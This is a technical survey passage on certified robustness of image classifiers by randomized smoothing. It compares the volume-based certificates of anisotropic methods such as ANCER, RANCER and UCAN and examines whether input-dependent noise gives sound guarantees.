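Restoring the constant gives a length that is comparable across shapes. The *equivalent radius* of a region is the radius of the Euclidean ball with the same volume. Convex geometry has long had a name for it, the *volume radius*, which *A polynomial bound in Dvoretzky's theorem* (2026) defines in the same way. To convert a log-volume L, subtract the log-volume L₂ of the unit ℓ2 ball and divide by the dimension:

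log₁₀(equivalent radius) = (L − L₂)/d.

On CIFAR-10, this is (L + 3,465.6)/3,072. Applied to the three unit balls, it gives:

| Unit ball, d = 3,072 | Log-volume | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −8,457 | 0.024 |
| ℓ2 | −3,466 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 925 | 26.9 |

The last column also gives the factors for converting proxy radii to equivalent radii. An ellipsoid's proxy radius is already its equivalent radius, but a generalized cross-polytope's must be multiplied by 0.024 and a box's by 26.9. These two factors apply only at this dimension. For large d, the cross-polytope factor is about 1.32/√d and the box factor is about 0.48√d.

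The conversion also shows that some enormous volume ratios correspond to small differences in length. At d = 3,072, a volume difference of 100 orders of magnitude changes the equivalent radius by a factor of 10^(100/3,072) ≈ 1.08, or about 8%. A tenfold change in radius requires a volume difference of 3,072 orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, 100 orders of magnitude change the radius by only 0.15%. This matters when interpreting published log-volumes, which for CIFAR-10 run from about −9,600 to −3,200.

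The *input cube*, the set of feasible inputs when every coordinate lies in an interval of length 1, is an upper reference point. Its volume is 1 and its log-volume 0, so its equivalent radius on CIFAR-10 is 10^(3,465.6/3,072) ≈ 13.4. The equivalent radius is 6.8 for MNIST, which has 784 coordinates, and 94 for ImageNet. A region with a larger equivalent radius than the input cube must extend beyond the feasible inputs, but much smaller regions can too. The closed formulas include the infeasible part in the volume.

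A ball with a radius close to 13.4 can still have far less volume than the cube. At 90% of that radius, it has only about 10^−141 of the cube's volume. A ball of radius 0.5, which is 3.7% of 13.4, has the same volume as a small cube with a side of 0.037. In that small cube, every colour value could change independently by up to 4.7 brightness levels in either direction.

The equivalent radius orders regions exactly as volume does, so it has the same limitations. On CIFAR-10, for example, the equivalent radius of an ℓ1 certificate of radius 1 is about a twentieth of that of an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5, although each certificate covers perturbations that the other does not.

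## Fitting ellipsoidal regions by maximizing their volume

An ellipsoidal certificate extends further along coordinates with more noise. A method that certifies ellipsoids therefore needs a proof linking the half-axes to the noise and a way to choose the noise for each input.

### A proof from the slope of the class scores

Eiras and colleagues start by bounding how fast a classifier's scores can change. A function is *L-Lipschitz* in a norm if moving the input by a distance t in that norm changes the function's value by at most Lt. Suppose every class score is L-Lipschitz and the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's by G. Moving the input by t can lower the top score by at most Lt and raise the runner-up's by at most Lt, so the prediction cannot change while t < G/(2L).

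A useful value of L is hard to find for an ordinary neural network, but when a classifier is smoothed, the noise distribution determines a value that holds for every base classifier.

Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_i in coordinate i, and let p_c be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to class c. The proof uses Φ⁻¹(p_c) as the score of class c and measures perturbations by their scaled length,

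√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²).

In this norm L = 1, for the following reasons:

1. The slope of p_c in any scaled direction is the average of the base classifier's vote for c multiplied by the scaled noise in that direction.
2. Among all base classifiers with the same p_c, the slope is steepest for one that votes for c exactly on a half-space perpendicular to that direction. Its slope is the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p_c).
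3. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is 1 divided by that same density. The two factors cancel, so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_c) is at most 1.

The certified region is therefore the ellipsoid of perturbations whose scaled length is below ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). In the binary case, its half-axes are

a_i = σ_iΦ⁻¹(p_A).

When the noise scales are equal, the certified ellipsoid is the usual ball. In two dimensions, if the scales are 0.25 and 1 and p_A = 0.98, the half-axes are 0.51 and 2.05. The worst-case radius is 0.51 and the proxy radius is 1.03.

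The same argument works for uniform noise between −λ_i and λ_i in coordinate i. Moving this box of noise a short distance t along coordinate i removes a slab that holds a share t/(2λ_i) of the noise and adds an equal slab on the other side. No class probability can change by more than that share, so the probabilities themselves are ½-Lipschitz in the scaled ℓ1 norm. The certified region is a generalized cross-polytope:

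|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d ≤ p_A − p_B.

In the binary case, the half-axes are λ_i(2p_A − 1), or 0.96λ_i for p_A = 0.98. They cannot exceed λ_i, however confident the classifier is.

### A proof by stretching the coordinates

Hong and colleagues avoid a new analysis for each kind of noise. They take any known certificate for isotropic noise ε, with certified radius R in some ℓp norm, and stretch it. Let S be an invertible matrix and μ a fixed vector, and smooth the base classifier f with the noise Sε + μ instead of ε. Now define a second classifier,

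f′(z) = f(x + S(z − x) + μ).

If f′ receives the isotropic noisy copy x + ε, it returns what f returns for x + Sε + μ. The two classifiers therefore have the same class probabilities at x, and the known certificate applies to f′. Moving the input of f′ by δ moves the input of f by Sδ. So the prediction of the anisotropically smoothed classifier stays the same for every perturbation δ′ with

‖S⁻¹δ′‖_p ≤ R.

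If S is diagonal with entries σ_i, the half-axes are σ_iR. This result turns every isotropic certificate into an anisotropic one, including those for Laplace noise and for the ℓ∞ norm. The region's formula does not contain the offset μ, but shifting the noise by μ can change p_A and therefore R.

For Gaussian and uniform noise, the Lipschitz argument gives exactly the same region as the proof by Hong and colleagues, although they claim that their certificates are tighter. The Lipschitz argument also covers mixtures of Gaussians with different shapes, which stretching does not. But the certificate for mixtures is much weaker because it bounds the slope of the probability rather than the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the probability. For a mixture with a single component, p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, it certifies 0.38 noise scales, compared with 2.05 from the direct formula.

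### How ANCER chooses the noise scales

Both proofs hold for any noise scales, but some choices give much larger regions than others. Increasing a scale directly lengthens the corresponding half-axis, but it also adds noise, which usually lowers p_A and shortens all the half-axes.

ANCER searches for the best trade-off separately for each input. Write r for the factor ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which depends on all the scales. The problem is to

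maximize r × (σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d), subject to r × min σ_i ≥ r_iso,

where r_iso is the largest radius found for the same input with isotropic noise. The objective is the proxy radius, and the constraint applies to the worst-case radius.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so Eiras and colleagues relax it. They add the worst-case radius, multiplied by a weight κ, to the objective and replace the constraint with a lower limit on each scale. The procedure is as follows:

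1. Find the isotropic noise level that maximizes the radius for this input, using a method that Alfarra and colleagues introduced in *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Start every scale at this level.
2. Draw 100 standard noise samples, multiply them by the current scales and estimate r from the average class scores.
3. Adjust the scales by one step of Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer, and reset any scale that has fallen below its starting value.
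4. Repeat the second and third steps 100 times, then run the usual certification with fresh samples.

The printed code accepts a value for κ but never uses it, which amounts to a weight of 1.

The relaxed version does not guarantee the original constraint. No scale can fall below its starting value, but r can, so the worst-case radius may end up smaller than r_iso. How often this happens depends on the network. On ImageNet, with networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, the ellipsoid's worst-case radius was at least as large as the radii of both competing balls on 94% of inputs, a larger share than for any CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise.

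### What ANCER gained

Eiras and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. They compared ANCER with fixed isotropic noise and with isotropic noise optimized for each input. For Gaussian noise, they used networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, by MACER and by SmoothAdv, which trains on attacked noisy images. For uniform noise, they followed the training method of Yang and colleagues. At each radius, they report the best result among networks trained at different noise levels. These are the averages:

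| Data set, norm and training | Fixed noise, radius | Isotropic per input, radius | ANCER, worst-case radius | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, Cohen | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, SmoothAdv | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, Cohen | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, SmoothAdv | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 |
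| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, Yang | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1, Yang | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

On CIFAR-10, an ellipsoid with a proxy radius of 1.772 has 616 orders of magnitude more volume than a ball of radius 1.117.

In the last row, the average worst-case radius barely changes, while the proxy radius more than doubles. Comparing only worst-case radii would hide the benefit of anisotropic noise here.

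With Gaussian noise, the worst-case radius also grew, even though ANCER maximizes volume. One reason is that the relaxed objective includes this radius. To check whether ANCER simply benefits from extra optimization, Eiras and colleagues gave the isotropic method 100 more steps on a CIFAR-10 network, so that both methods had the same total. The isotropic scale was similar to ANCER's smallest scale, but ANCER still had a much larger r. Since ANCER never lowers a scale below its starting value, adding noise to some coordinates apparently made the smoothed classifier more confident. The largest scales generally fell on background pixels, where noise may hide evidence for competing classes.

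ANCER does not always improve certified accuracy. With the MACER-trained networks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 24% with fixed noise, 17% with isotropic noise chosen per input and 15% with ANCER. ANCER still had the highest average radius of the three, so a higher average radius does not guarantee higher accuracy at a given radius.

Using the same ellipsoid shape for every input worked poorly. Eiras and colleagues averaged the optimized scales over the test set and used that average throughout, with a SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 1. The average worst-case radius was 0.329 and the proxy radius 0.379, both well below the 0.565 that fixed isotropic noise achieved with the same network. They take this as evidence that different inputs need different shapes. But accuracy at radius zero also fell, from 45% to 29%, so the averaged noise may have been too strong. A comparison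 with isotropic noise of the same average strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

The optimization takes fairly little computing time. On ImageNet, ANCER took 147 seconds per image, compared with 109.5 for fixed noise, because drawing 100,000 samples takes up most of the time in both cases. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the times were 2.7 and 1.6 seconds. ANCER's times include the search for the noise scales, but not the additional work of proving that certificates with different noise for each input are valid together.

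### Rotating the axes

ANCER's ellipsoids can stretch only along the coordinate axes, which for an image correspond to individual colour values, so they fit poorly when the safe region extends along a direction that combines many pixels. *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) also rotates the ellipsoid. It draws noise with a separate scale for each coordinate and multiplies it by a rotation matrix U. The half-axes then lie along the columns of U, and the scales still determine their lengths. Rotation does not change volume, so the formula for the proxy radius stays the same.

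Optimizing U directly would take a great deal of computation, since it has d² entries. Instead, Rumezhak and colleagues compute the *Hessian* of the loss at the input, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. They use its eigenvectors as the axes and then maximize the volume over the scales. Unlike in ANCER, the objective has no term for the worst-case radius, and the limits on each scale allow it to fall below the isotropic starting value.

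They use these axes because the classifier tends to be least robust along directions of high curvature, and they suggest adding more noise in those directions to make it more robust there. The Hessian determines only the directions, while the optimization sets how much noise each one receives. When they set the noise scales directly from the Hessian's eigenvalues, or started the search from them, the noise became too strong and the results were worse.

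On CIFAR-10, rotation brought a moderate improvement over ANCER:

| Size | ANCER, accuracy by worst-case radius | RANCER, by worst-case radius | ANCER, by proxy radius | RANCER, by proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 48% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 28% | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 7% | 11% | 29% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 13% |

The average worst-case radius rose from 0.46 to 0.53 and the average proxy radius from 0.72 to 0.80. These numbers are not comparable with those that Eiras and colleagues report, because the underlying network was much weaker at these radii. With fixed noise, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 1%, compared with 51% for the Cohen-trained networks in the ANCER experiments.

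The rotation makes certification slower and requires more memory. Certification took 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER on the same hardware, and memory limited the batch size to 4 instead of 128. The method must also store U for every certified input. On CIFAR-10, U has 9.4 million entries, or about 38 megabytes at four bytes each. On ImageNet, it would take about 91 gigabytes per image. Rumezhak and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10.

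### Generating the noise with a network

Hong and colleagues replace the search with a *noise parameter generator*, which supplies the scale σ_i and, in two of its three versions, the offset μ_i for each coordinate. They call the whole method UCAN. The versions differ in how closely they fit the noise to the input:

- The pattern-wise generator uses a fixed formula. The noise is weakest at the centre of the image, where the object usually is, and grows with the square of the distance from it. The offset is zero.
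- The dataset-wise generator is a small neural network with a constant input. It learns one map of scales and one map of offsets for the whole data set.
- The certification-wise generator takes the image itself as input. One convolutional network produces the offsets, and another uses the shifted image to produce the scales.

Both learned generators train together with the base classifier. The loss combines the classification error on noisy images with a term that favours large scales. This term is the mean of the scales' logarithms, which corresponds to their geometric mean, when the goal is to increase volume, and the smallest scale when the goal is to increase the worst-case radius. R does not appear in either loss, but Hong and colleagues expect it to rise as the classifier labels noisy images more accurately.

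One learned map can succeed where the averaged ANCER scales failed, perhaps because joint training teaches the classifier to work with that particular noise. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the dataset-wise generator raised certified accuracy modestly when measured by worst-case radius and much more when measured by proxy radius. It could put less noise on important pixels and more on the rest, which helps the geometric mean but not the minimum. On CIFAR-10, the pattern-wise generator slightly reduced certified accuracy measured by worst-case radius. The certification-wise generator did best throughout.

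It also needs no optimization for each new input. Training it took about 32 minutes on one H100 processor, and certifying an ImageNet image took 27.43 seconds, compared with 27.09 for ordinary smoothing.

### UCAN's results and two problems with reading them

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The UCAN columns show results for the certification-wise generator, and the isotropic column gives the best earlier isotropic result that Hong and colleagues list at each size. The ANCER column gives the best result at each worst-case radius among the networks that Eiras and colleagues tested.

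| Size | Isotropic | ANCER | UCAN, worst-case radius | UCAN, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 77% | 81% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 57% | – | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 45% | 53% | 77% | 74% |
| 1.25 | 41% | – | 75% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 31% | 73% | 68% |
| 1.75 | 32% | – | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 17% | 68% | 61% |
| 2.25 | 23% | – | 65% | 57% |

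On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are:

| Size | Isotropic | ANCER | UCAN, worst-case radius | UCAN, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 1 | 48% | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| 2 | 31% | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| 3 | 23% | 32% | 43% | 47% |
| 3.5 | 19% | – | 38% | 42% |

UCAN's advantage is at large sizes. Its headline improvement of 182.6% is the rise from 23% to 65% at radius 2.25 on CIFAR-10. At small sizes, ANCER does as well or better. The tables in the UCAN paper partly hide this because their CIFAR-10 row for ANCER contains the results for MACER-trained networks, such as 67% at radius 0.5, although the Cohen-trained networks reached 77%. UCAN also used a deeper network on CIFAR-10, with 110 layers to ANCER's 18.

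The CIFAR-10 results also appear inconsistent. From size 1 upwards, UCAN's accuracy by worst-case radius exceeds its accuracy by proxy radius, and at 2.25 the figures are 65% and 57%. A single set of certificates cannot produce both figures, because an ellipsoid's proxy radius is never smaller than its worst-case radius. Every input counted in the 65% would also have to be counted in the 57%.

The most likely explanation is that the columns come from two separately trained models, one for each loss. Hong and colleagues describe both losses but do not say which model produced which results. On MNIST, accuracy by worst-case radius is also higher, at 97% against 94% for size 2.25. On ImageNet the order is as expected, which is consistent with either one model or two.

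If the CIFAR-10 results come from two models, the one trained for worst-case radius also certified larger volumes. At least 65% of its certificates were correct and had a proxy radius of 2.25 or more, compared with 57% for the model trained for volume. In that case, the gap between the columns does not measure how stretched the regions are.

A second problem is that regions with a large worst-case radius cannot be very stretched. In the main experiments, Hong and colleagues multiply standard Gaussian noise by scales that the certification-wise generator caps at 1. With 100,000 samples, Φ⁻¹(p_A) cannot exceed about 3.8. If the tables use the same settings, a worst-case radius of 2.25 requires every scale to be at least 2.25/3.8 ≈ 0.59, so the longest half-axis is at most 1.7 times the shortest. For a radius of 3.5 on ImageNet, it is at most about 1.09 times the shortest.

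Results for other norms support this reading. With Gaussian noise, UCAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 47% at ℓ1 radius 3.5 and zero at radius 4. With uniform noise of variance 1, the limit would be √3 ≈ 1.73, and certified accuracy is 76% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.

Shape alone is therefore unlikely to explain UCAN's advantage at large radii, and the offset is a more plausible explanation. Hong and colleagues observe that the certification-wise generator compensates for strong noise with large offsets, which keeps the object recognizable. But the generator computes these offsets from the unaltered image, so a separate check is needed to determine whether the certificate still holds when an attacker supplies a different image.

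## Checking that the certificate holds for the classifier in use

The volume of a region measures robustness only if the deployed system gives every input in that region the same label. The usual proof does not establish this for methods that choose the noise separately for each input (*input-dependent smoothing*), such as ANCER, RANCER and UCAN's certification-wise generator.

### A certificate that its own system contradicts

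The Gaussian proof compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, so it applies to the classifier g_x, which uses the noise chosen for x at every input. An input-dependent system labels x + δ with noise chosen for x + δ. Its label there comes from a different classifier, g_{x+δ}, and the proof at x does not constrain that label.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can fail. The base classifier labels every number between 0.9 and 1.1 as B and every other number as A. The system may use any noise scale from 0.05 to 1. For each input, it finds the winning class at scale 0.05 and then picks the scale that gives this class the largest certified radius.

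- At input 0, the winning class is A and the best scale is 1. About 4.8% of the noisy copies land between 0.9 and 1.1, so p_A ≈ 0.952 and the radius is 1.66. The system claims that it returns A everywhere from −1.66 to 1.66.
- At input 1, the winning class is B, with 95% of the votes. A larger scale would only shrink its radius, so the system keeps the scale at 0.05 and returns B.

Input 1 lies in the interval where the system supposedly always returns A. The system also certifies the label B from 0.92 to 1.08, so its two certificates contradict each other.

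At scale 1, input 1 would get label A with 92% of the votes, so the first certificate is correct for g_0. It is wrong only for the system that chooses a new scale at each input.

### How much the noise may vary

One remedy is to let the noise vary with the input and account for that variation in the proof. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows when this is possible for Gaussian noise with the same scale in every coordinate.

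The check uses the base classifier that loses the most votes between an input x₀ with scale σ₀ and a perturbed input x₁ with scale σ₁. Its boundary is flat if the scales are equal, as in the standard proof, and a sphere if they differ. For σ₁ < σ₀, this classifier returns B inside a ball centred beyond x₁ on the line from x₀. For σ₁ > σ₀, it returns B outside a ball centred on the opposite side of x₀ from x₁. The perturbed input is certified if B's share of the votes there stays below one half. This share has no closed formula, but a program can compute it from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared distance between a Gaussian point and a fixed point.

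In high dimensions, even a slight difference in noise scale can void the certificate. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.86, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. At σ = 0.2435, the typical length is 13.5. A base classifier that returns B on every noisy copy within 13.5 of x gives B about 2% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and half of them at σ = 0.2435. So when p_A = 0.98, a 2.6% drop in the noise scale is enough to void the certificate, even for a perturbed input arbitrarily close to x.

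Súkeník and colleagues derive a threshold for the ratio σ₁/σ₀. Below it, no perturbed input can be certified at any distance:

| Data set | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The true limits are stricter than the bound from Súkeník and colleagues, which they describe as very tight. For CIFAR-10 and p_A = 0.9, computing the shares directly gives 0.984, while their bound gives 0.973. A perturbation of positive length also uses up part of the margin, leaving less room for a change in scale.

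These thresholds are for isotropic noise, but similar limits apply to ANCER's separate scales. A first-order version of the calculation shows that with p_A = 0.98 on CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square change in the scales between x and x + δ can be only about 2.6%. This limit applies even if the changes cancel out in the volume, so lengthening half of the axes by 3% and shortening the rest by 3% is already too much.

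To certify a whole ball, Súkeník and colleagues require the scale to be *semi-elastic* with a constant r:

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r‖x₀ − x₁‖.

At distance R, the scale then lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). Checking these two extremes is provably enough, because any scale between them is less harmful. The certified radius is the largest R for which B's worst-case share stays below one half at both extremes.

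They tested a scale that grows with the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images, with r = 0.01 and 0.02. At r = 0.01, the scale can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this varying scale gave better certified accuracy than constant noise at base scales of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally worse accuracy at 0.5. The main gain was in certified accuracy, which no longer dropped to zero at the sampling ceiling. Accuracy at radius zero did not differ significantly. Numerical instability prevented them from using the method on ImageNet.

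Súkeník and colleagues conclude that input-dependent smoothing has limited potential to improve on constant noise. They also say that several earlier methods, including ANCER, use an invalid methodology. This criticism applies to ANCER's certificates when they are used without an additional safeguard, but the ANCER paper describes one.

### Storing certified regions

The repair comes from Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, who recognized that a system with a new noise scale for every input could return a different label inside a region it had certified. Their system stores every input it has handled, with its label and certified region. It computes a label and a region for each new input in the usual way and then compares them with the memory:

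1. If the new region overlaps only stored regions with the same label, the system stores it unchanged.
2. If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system gives it the stored label and keeps only the part of its region inside the stored one.
3. If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different label but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer do.

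The memory reuses the stored label, not the stored noise, so any later input inside a stored region receives that region's label and the certificate holds by construction.

Eiras and colleagues adapted the procedure to ellipsoids and cross-polytopes. They acknowledge that without it, certification of the overall classifier is "not necessarily sound". In their reported results, the system abstains whenever two regions intersect, which they call the worst case for their method.

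One drawback is that results depend on the order of the inputs. In the one-dimensional example, if input 0 arrives first, the system stores the interval from −1.66 to 1.66 with label A, so input 1 also gets A. If input 1 arrives first, it gets B with a radius of 0.084. Input 0 still gets A, but its radius shrinks from 1.66 to 0.92. An attacker who can submit inputs early can therefore influence the labels of later ones.

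Alfarra and colleagues found no overlap between regions with different labels in any of their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Eiras and colleagues found few intersections. Order therefore had almost no effect on the published numbers. The memory may still be necessary, because these checks compare test images with one another, and those images are far apart. The fault involves two nearby inputs, x and x + δ, and the test set contains no such pairs.

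The second drawback is that storage and search time grow in proportion to the number N of stored inputs. For ANCER on ImageNet, storing an image and its noise scales takes about 1.2 megabytes at four bytes per number, so a million inputs would need 1.2 terabytes. Eiras and colleagues suggest search structures that avoid comparing each new input with every stored one, and recommend the method for offline use.

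Prediction also becomes as slow as certification, because the memory needs a certified region for every new input. Eiras and colleagues propose clearing the memory when the model is updated, but this removes the protection for regions certified earlier.

The deeper doubt is about what the certificate shows, since Alfarra and colleagues concede that the memory could, in principle, work with an arbitrary radius for every input. A system could store a ball of radius 5 around each image without any smoothing, and the lookup would still enforce the label inside it. The guarantee therefore comes from the lookup, and the Gaussian formula is only a way to choose the region's size.

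Alfarra and colleagues reply that arbitrary radii would perform badly. Radii that are too large cause later inputs to fall inside earlier regions and receive wrong labels, while choosing radii that are too small lowers certified accuracy at large radii. They think combining the memory with smoothing gives a better trade-off.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because large radii are penalized only when regions overlap, and in the experiments regions with different labels never did. Every radius could therefore have been somewhat larger without changing any label, which would have raised the reported certified accuracy. Multiplying all half-axes by 1.1 on CIFAR-10 would also increase the volume by 127 orders of magnitude, and the memory would enforce the larger regions just as well until some of them overlapped.

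A volume certified with memory is valid for a system that keeps the memory, but it is only weak evidence of the smoothed classifier's own robustness. When it is compared with the volume of a method without memory, the method with memory has an extra source of guarantees.

### Fixing the noise from the clean input

Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN needs no memory because its certification-wise generator computes the scales σ(x) and offsets μ(x) from the clean input alone, so the same noise applies to every perturbed version of x. Earlier methods, they say, let the noise depend on both the input and the perturbation.

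They prove a version of their theorem for stretched noise in which the scales and offsets may depend on x. If R is the isotropic radius for the probability of class A at x under this noise, the smoothed classifier returns A at x + δ whenever

‖δ/σ(x)‖_p ≤ R,

with the division coordinate by coordinate.

The theorem is correct for g_x because it follows from the stretching argument when σ(x) and μ(x) are held fixed. The printed proof scales the input as well as the noise, but stretching around x corrects this error. The proof still uses σ(x) and μ(x) for the smoothed classifier at x + δ, so the theorem applies to a system that has access to x when it labels x + δ.

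The paper's prediction algorithm takes a base classifier, a method for generating noise, one input and a number of samples. It generates the noise first, and with the certification-wise generator it does this by running two networks on the input. After an attack, the algorithm receives only x + δ, not x, so it computes σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ) and returns the label of g_{x+δ}, which the theorem does not cover.

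The one-dimensional example satisfies all of the theorem's conditions, since the noise scale at input 0 depends only on input 0. But the system still returns B at input 1. Even when the noise depends only on the input, it can change when an attacker changes the input.

In the usual setting, the classifier receives only the altered image, x + δ. A system could reuse the noise of x if it also received x through a channel the attacker cannot reach, but it could then store the label of x and would have little need to classify x + δ.

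The offset makes the problem worse. Suppose that the scales stay constant and only the offset changes between x and x + δ. The change acts as an extra displacement, so the certificate holds only if the scaled length of

δ + μ(x + δ) − μ(x)

is at most R. If the scaled length of the offset's change can be up to L times that of δ, the guaranteed radius falls from R to R/(1 + L). The theorem sets no limit on L.

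In an extreme case, the theorem would certify a system in which the generator classifies the image and adds a strong pattern that encodes the predicted label, and the base classifier reads only that pattern. The noise would hardly affect the pattern, so p_A would be close to 1 and almost every input would receive the largest radius that sampling allows. Yet an attacker would need to fool only the generator, which is an ordinary network without noise. There is no evidence that UCAN's networks behave like this, but they train jointly with the base classifier on a loss that rewards correct labels under noise.

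Hong and colleagues point out that UCAN's pattern-wise and dataset-wise generators do not have this fault because they give x and x + δ the same noise, but these generators also gained less.

### Proving that the noise is constant nearby

A sound alternative is to choose the noise separately for each input and prove that the choice is the same for all nearby inputs. In some settings the proof takes no extra work. *AdaptDel* (2025) notes that the standard certificate covers Gaussian noise whose scale depends on the number of coordinates. Adding a perturbation to an image cannot change that number, so the attacker cannot affect the scale. An attack that inserts or deletes elements of a sequence can change that number, which makes a sound certificate harder to derive.

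Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, treat the case in which the scale depends on the image content. (The 2024 paper on the curse of dimensionality that also uses the term "dual randomized smoothing" describes a different method.) They prove that if σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the standard certificate with that scale gives radius R_c, the prediction is constant within

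min(R_σ, R_c).

Inside this ball, the system that chooses its own noise is the same as the classifier g_x, so the proof at x applies to the system in use.

The scale can be constant nearby if the system divides the input space into cells and stores one scale for each. Wang and colleagues did this in 2021, but their method builds the cells from the test inputs and so again depends on earlier inputs. Sun and colleagues instead treat the choice of scale as a classification problem and solve it by smoothing:

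1. A first network chooses a scale from a short list. The system smooths this network with a fixed noise level σ_e and certifies its choice, which gives R_σ.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen scale to label the image, which gives R_c.
3. The system returns the label with the smaller of the two radii.

They set σ_e at least as high as the largest scale on the list. Otherwise, the sampling ceiling on R_σ could limit the final radius.

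The total failure probability is at most the sum of the two certificates' failure probabilities, so allowing each stage 0.0005 keeps the total to at most 0.001. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Sun and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 60%, and the system needs no memory.

They credit their proof's Lipschitz argument with avoiding the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found, but the proof avoids them because the scale is constant. Those limits apply only when x₀ and x₁ have different scales. If the scales are equal, the worst classifier has the usual flat boundary, as Súkeník and colleagues also state. The original proof by Cohen and colleagues would therefore work just as well.

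The restriction now affects inputs near a point where the scale changes, because R_σ is small there. In the one-dimensional example, the scale must change somewhere between 0 and 1, so the certified radius at 0 must be less than 1, which rules out the false claim.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1. On ImageNet, the improvements are 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1 and 9.1% at 1.5. Choosing the noise for each input can therefore help even when the certificate is valid.

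This method certifies balls. The same argument would cover ellipsoids if the first network chose from a list of noise shapes, but the certificate would then hold only for the part of the ellipsoid within R_σ of the input. The equivalent radius of that part could not exceed R_σ, however long the ellipsoid's axes, so most of the volume that an ellipsoid gains over a ball could be lost.

### What to ask before comparing volumes

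The code that labels a new input usually settles whether a reported volume is valid. These questions are worth asking in order:

1. **Does the program compute any part of the noise from the input it receives?** If it does not, the standard proof applies to the whole region. This is the case for fixed noise and for UCAN's pattern-wise and dataset-wise generators.
2. **If it does, over what region is the noise provably constant, or provably slow enough to change?** Only the volume of the region that survives this check may enter the comparison. Without such a proof or a memory, as with UCAN's certification-wise generator, the reported volume belongs to g_x and not to the system in use.
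3. **Does the guarantee rely on a memory?** If so, the volumes must come from the regions after shrinking, and the paper should state the order of the inputs. A fair baseline would use the same memory with fixed noise.
4. **Does the stated confidence cover every random step?** A method that certifies both the noise and the label must divide the permitted error between them.

Another useful test is to attack the complete program, including its noise generator. If a perturbation inside the claimed region reliably changes the label, the certificate is wrong, though sampling allows a small probability of such failures. An unsuccessful attack doesn't show that the certificate holds, because the attack may have been too weak.

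## Bounding the volume from below when the region is cut by the input cube

Projected randomized smoothing uses the same noise for every input, so its certificates hold for the classifier in use without needing a memory. But the certified region is infinitely long in some directions, and even the volume of the part inside the input cube is very hard to compute. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on that volume.

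### Smoothing after a projection

The method keeps only the first p principal components of the training images, the directions along which the images vary most. Let U be the matrix whose p columns are these directions, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The system classifies an input x as follows:

1. Compute Uᵀx, a list of p numbers that gives the position of x along each kept direction.
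2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of these numbers.
3. Multiply the noisy list by U to reconstruct an image with d coordinates.
4. Run the base classifier on the reconstructed image, repeat with fresh noise, and return the most frequent class.

Reconstruction loses some detail, so Pfrommer and colleagues fine-tuned the base classifier with the projection in front of it. They kept 450 of the 3,072 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's images. The proof works for any set of perpendicular directions, but when they tried random directions on CIFAR-10, they kept 1,500 to preserve accuracy and still generally obtained weaker certificates.

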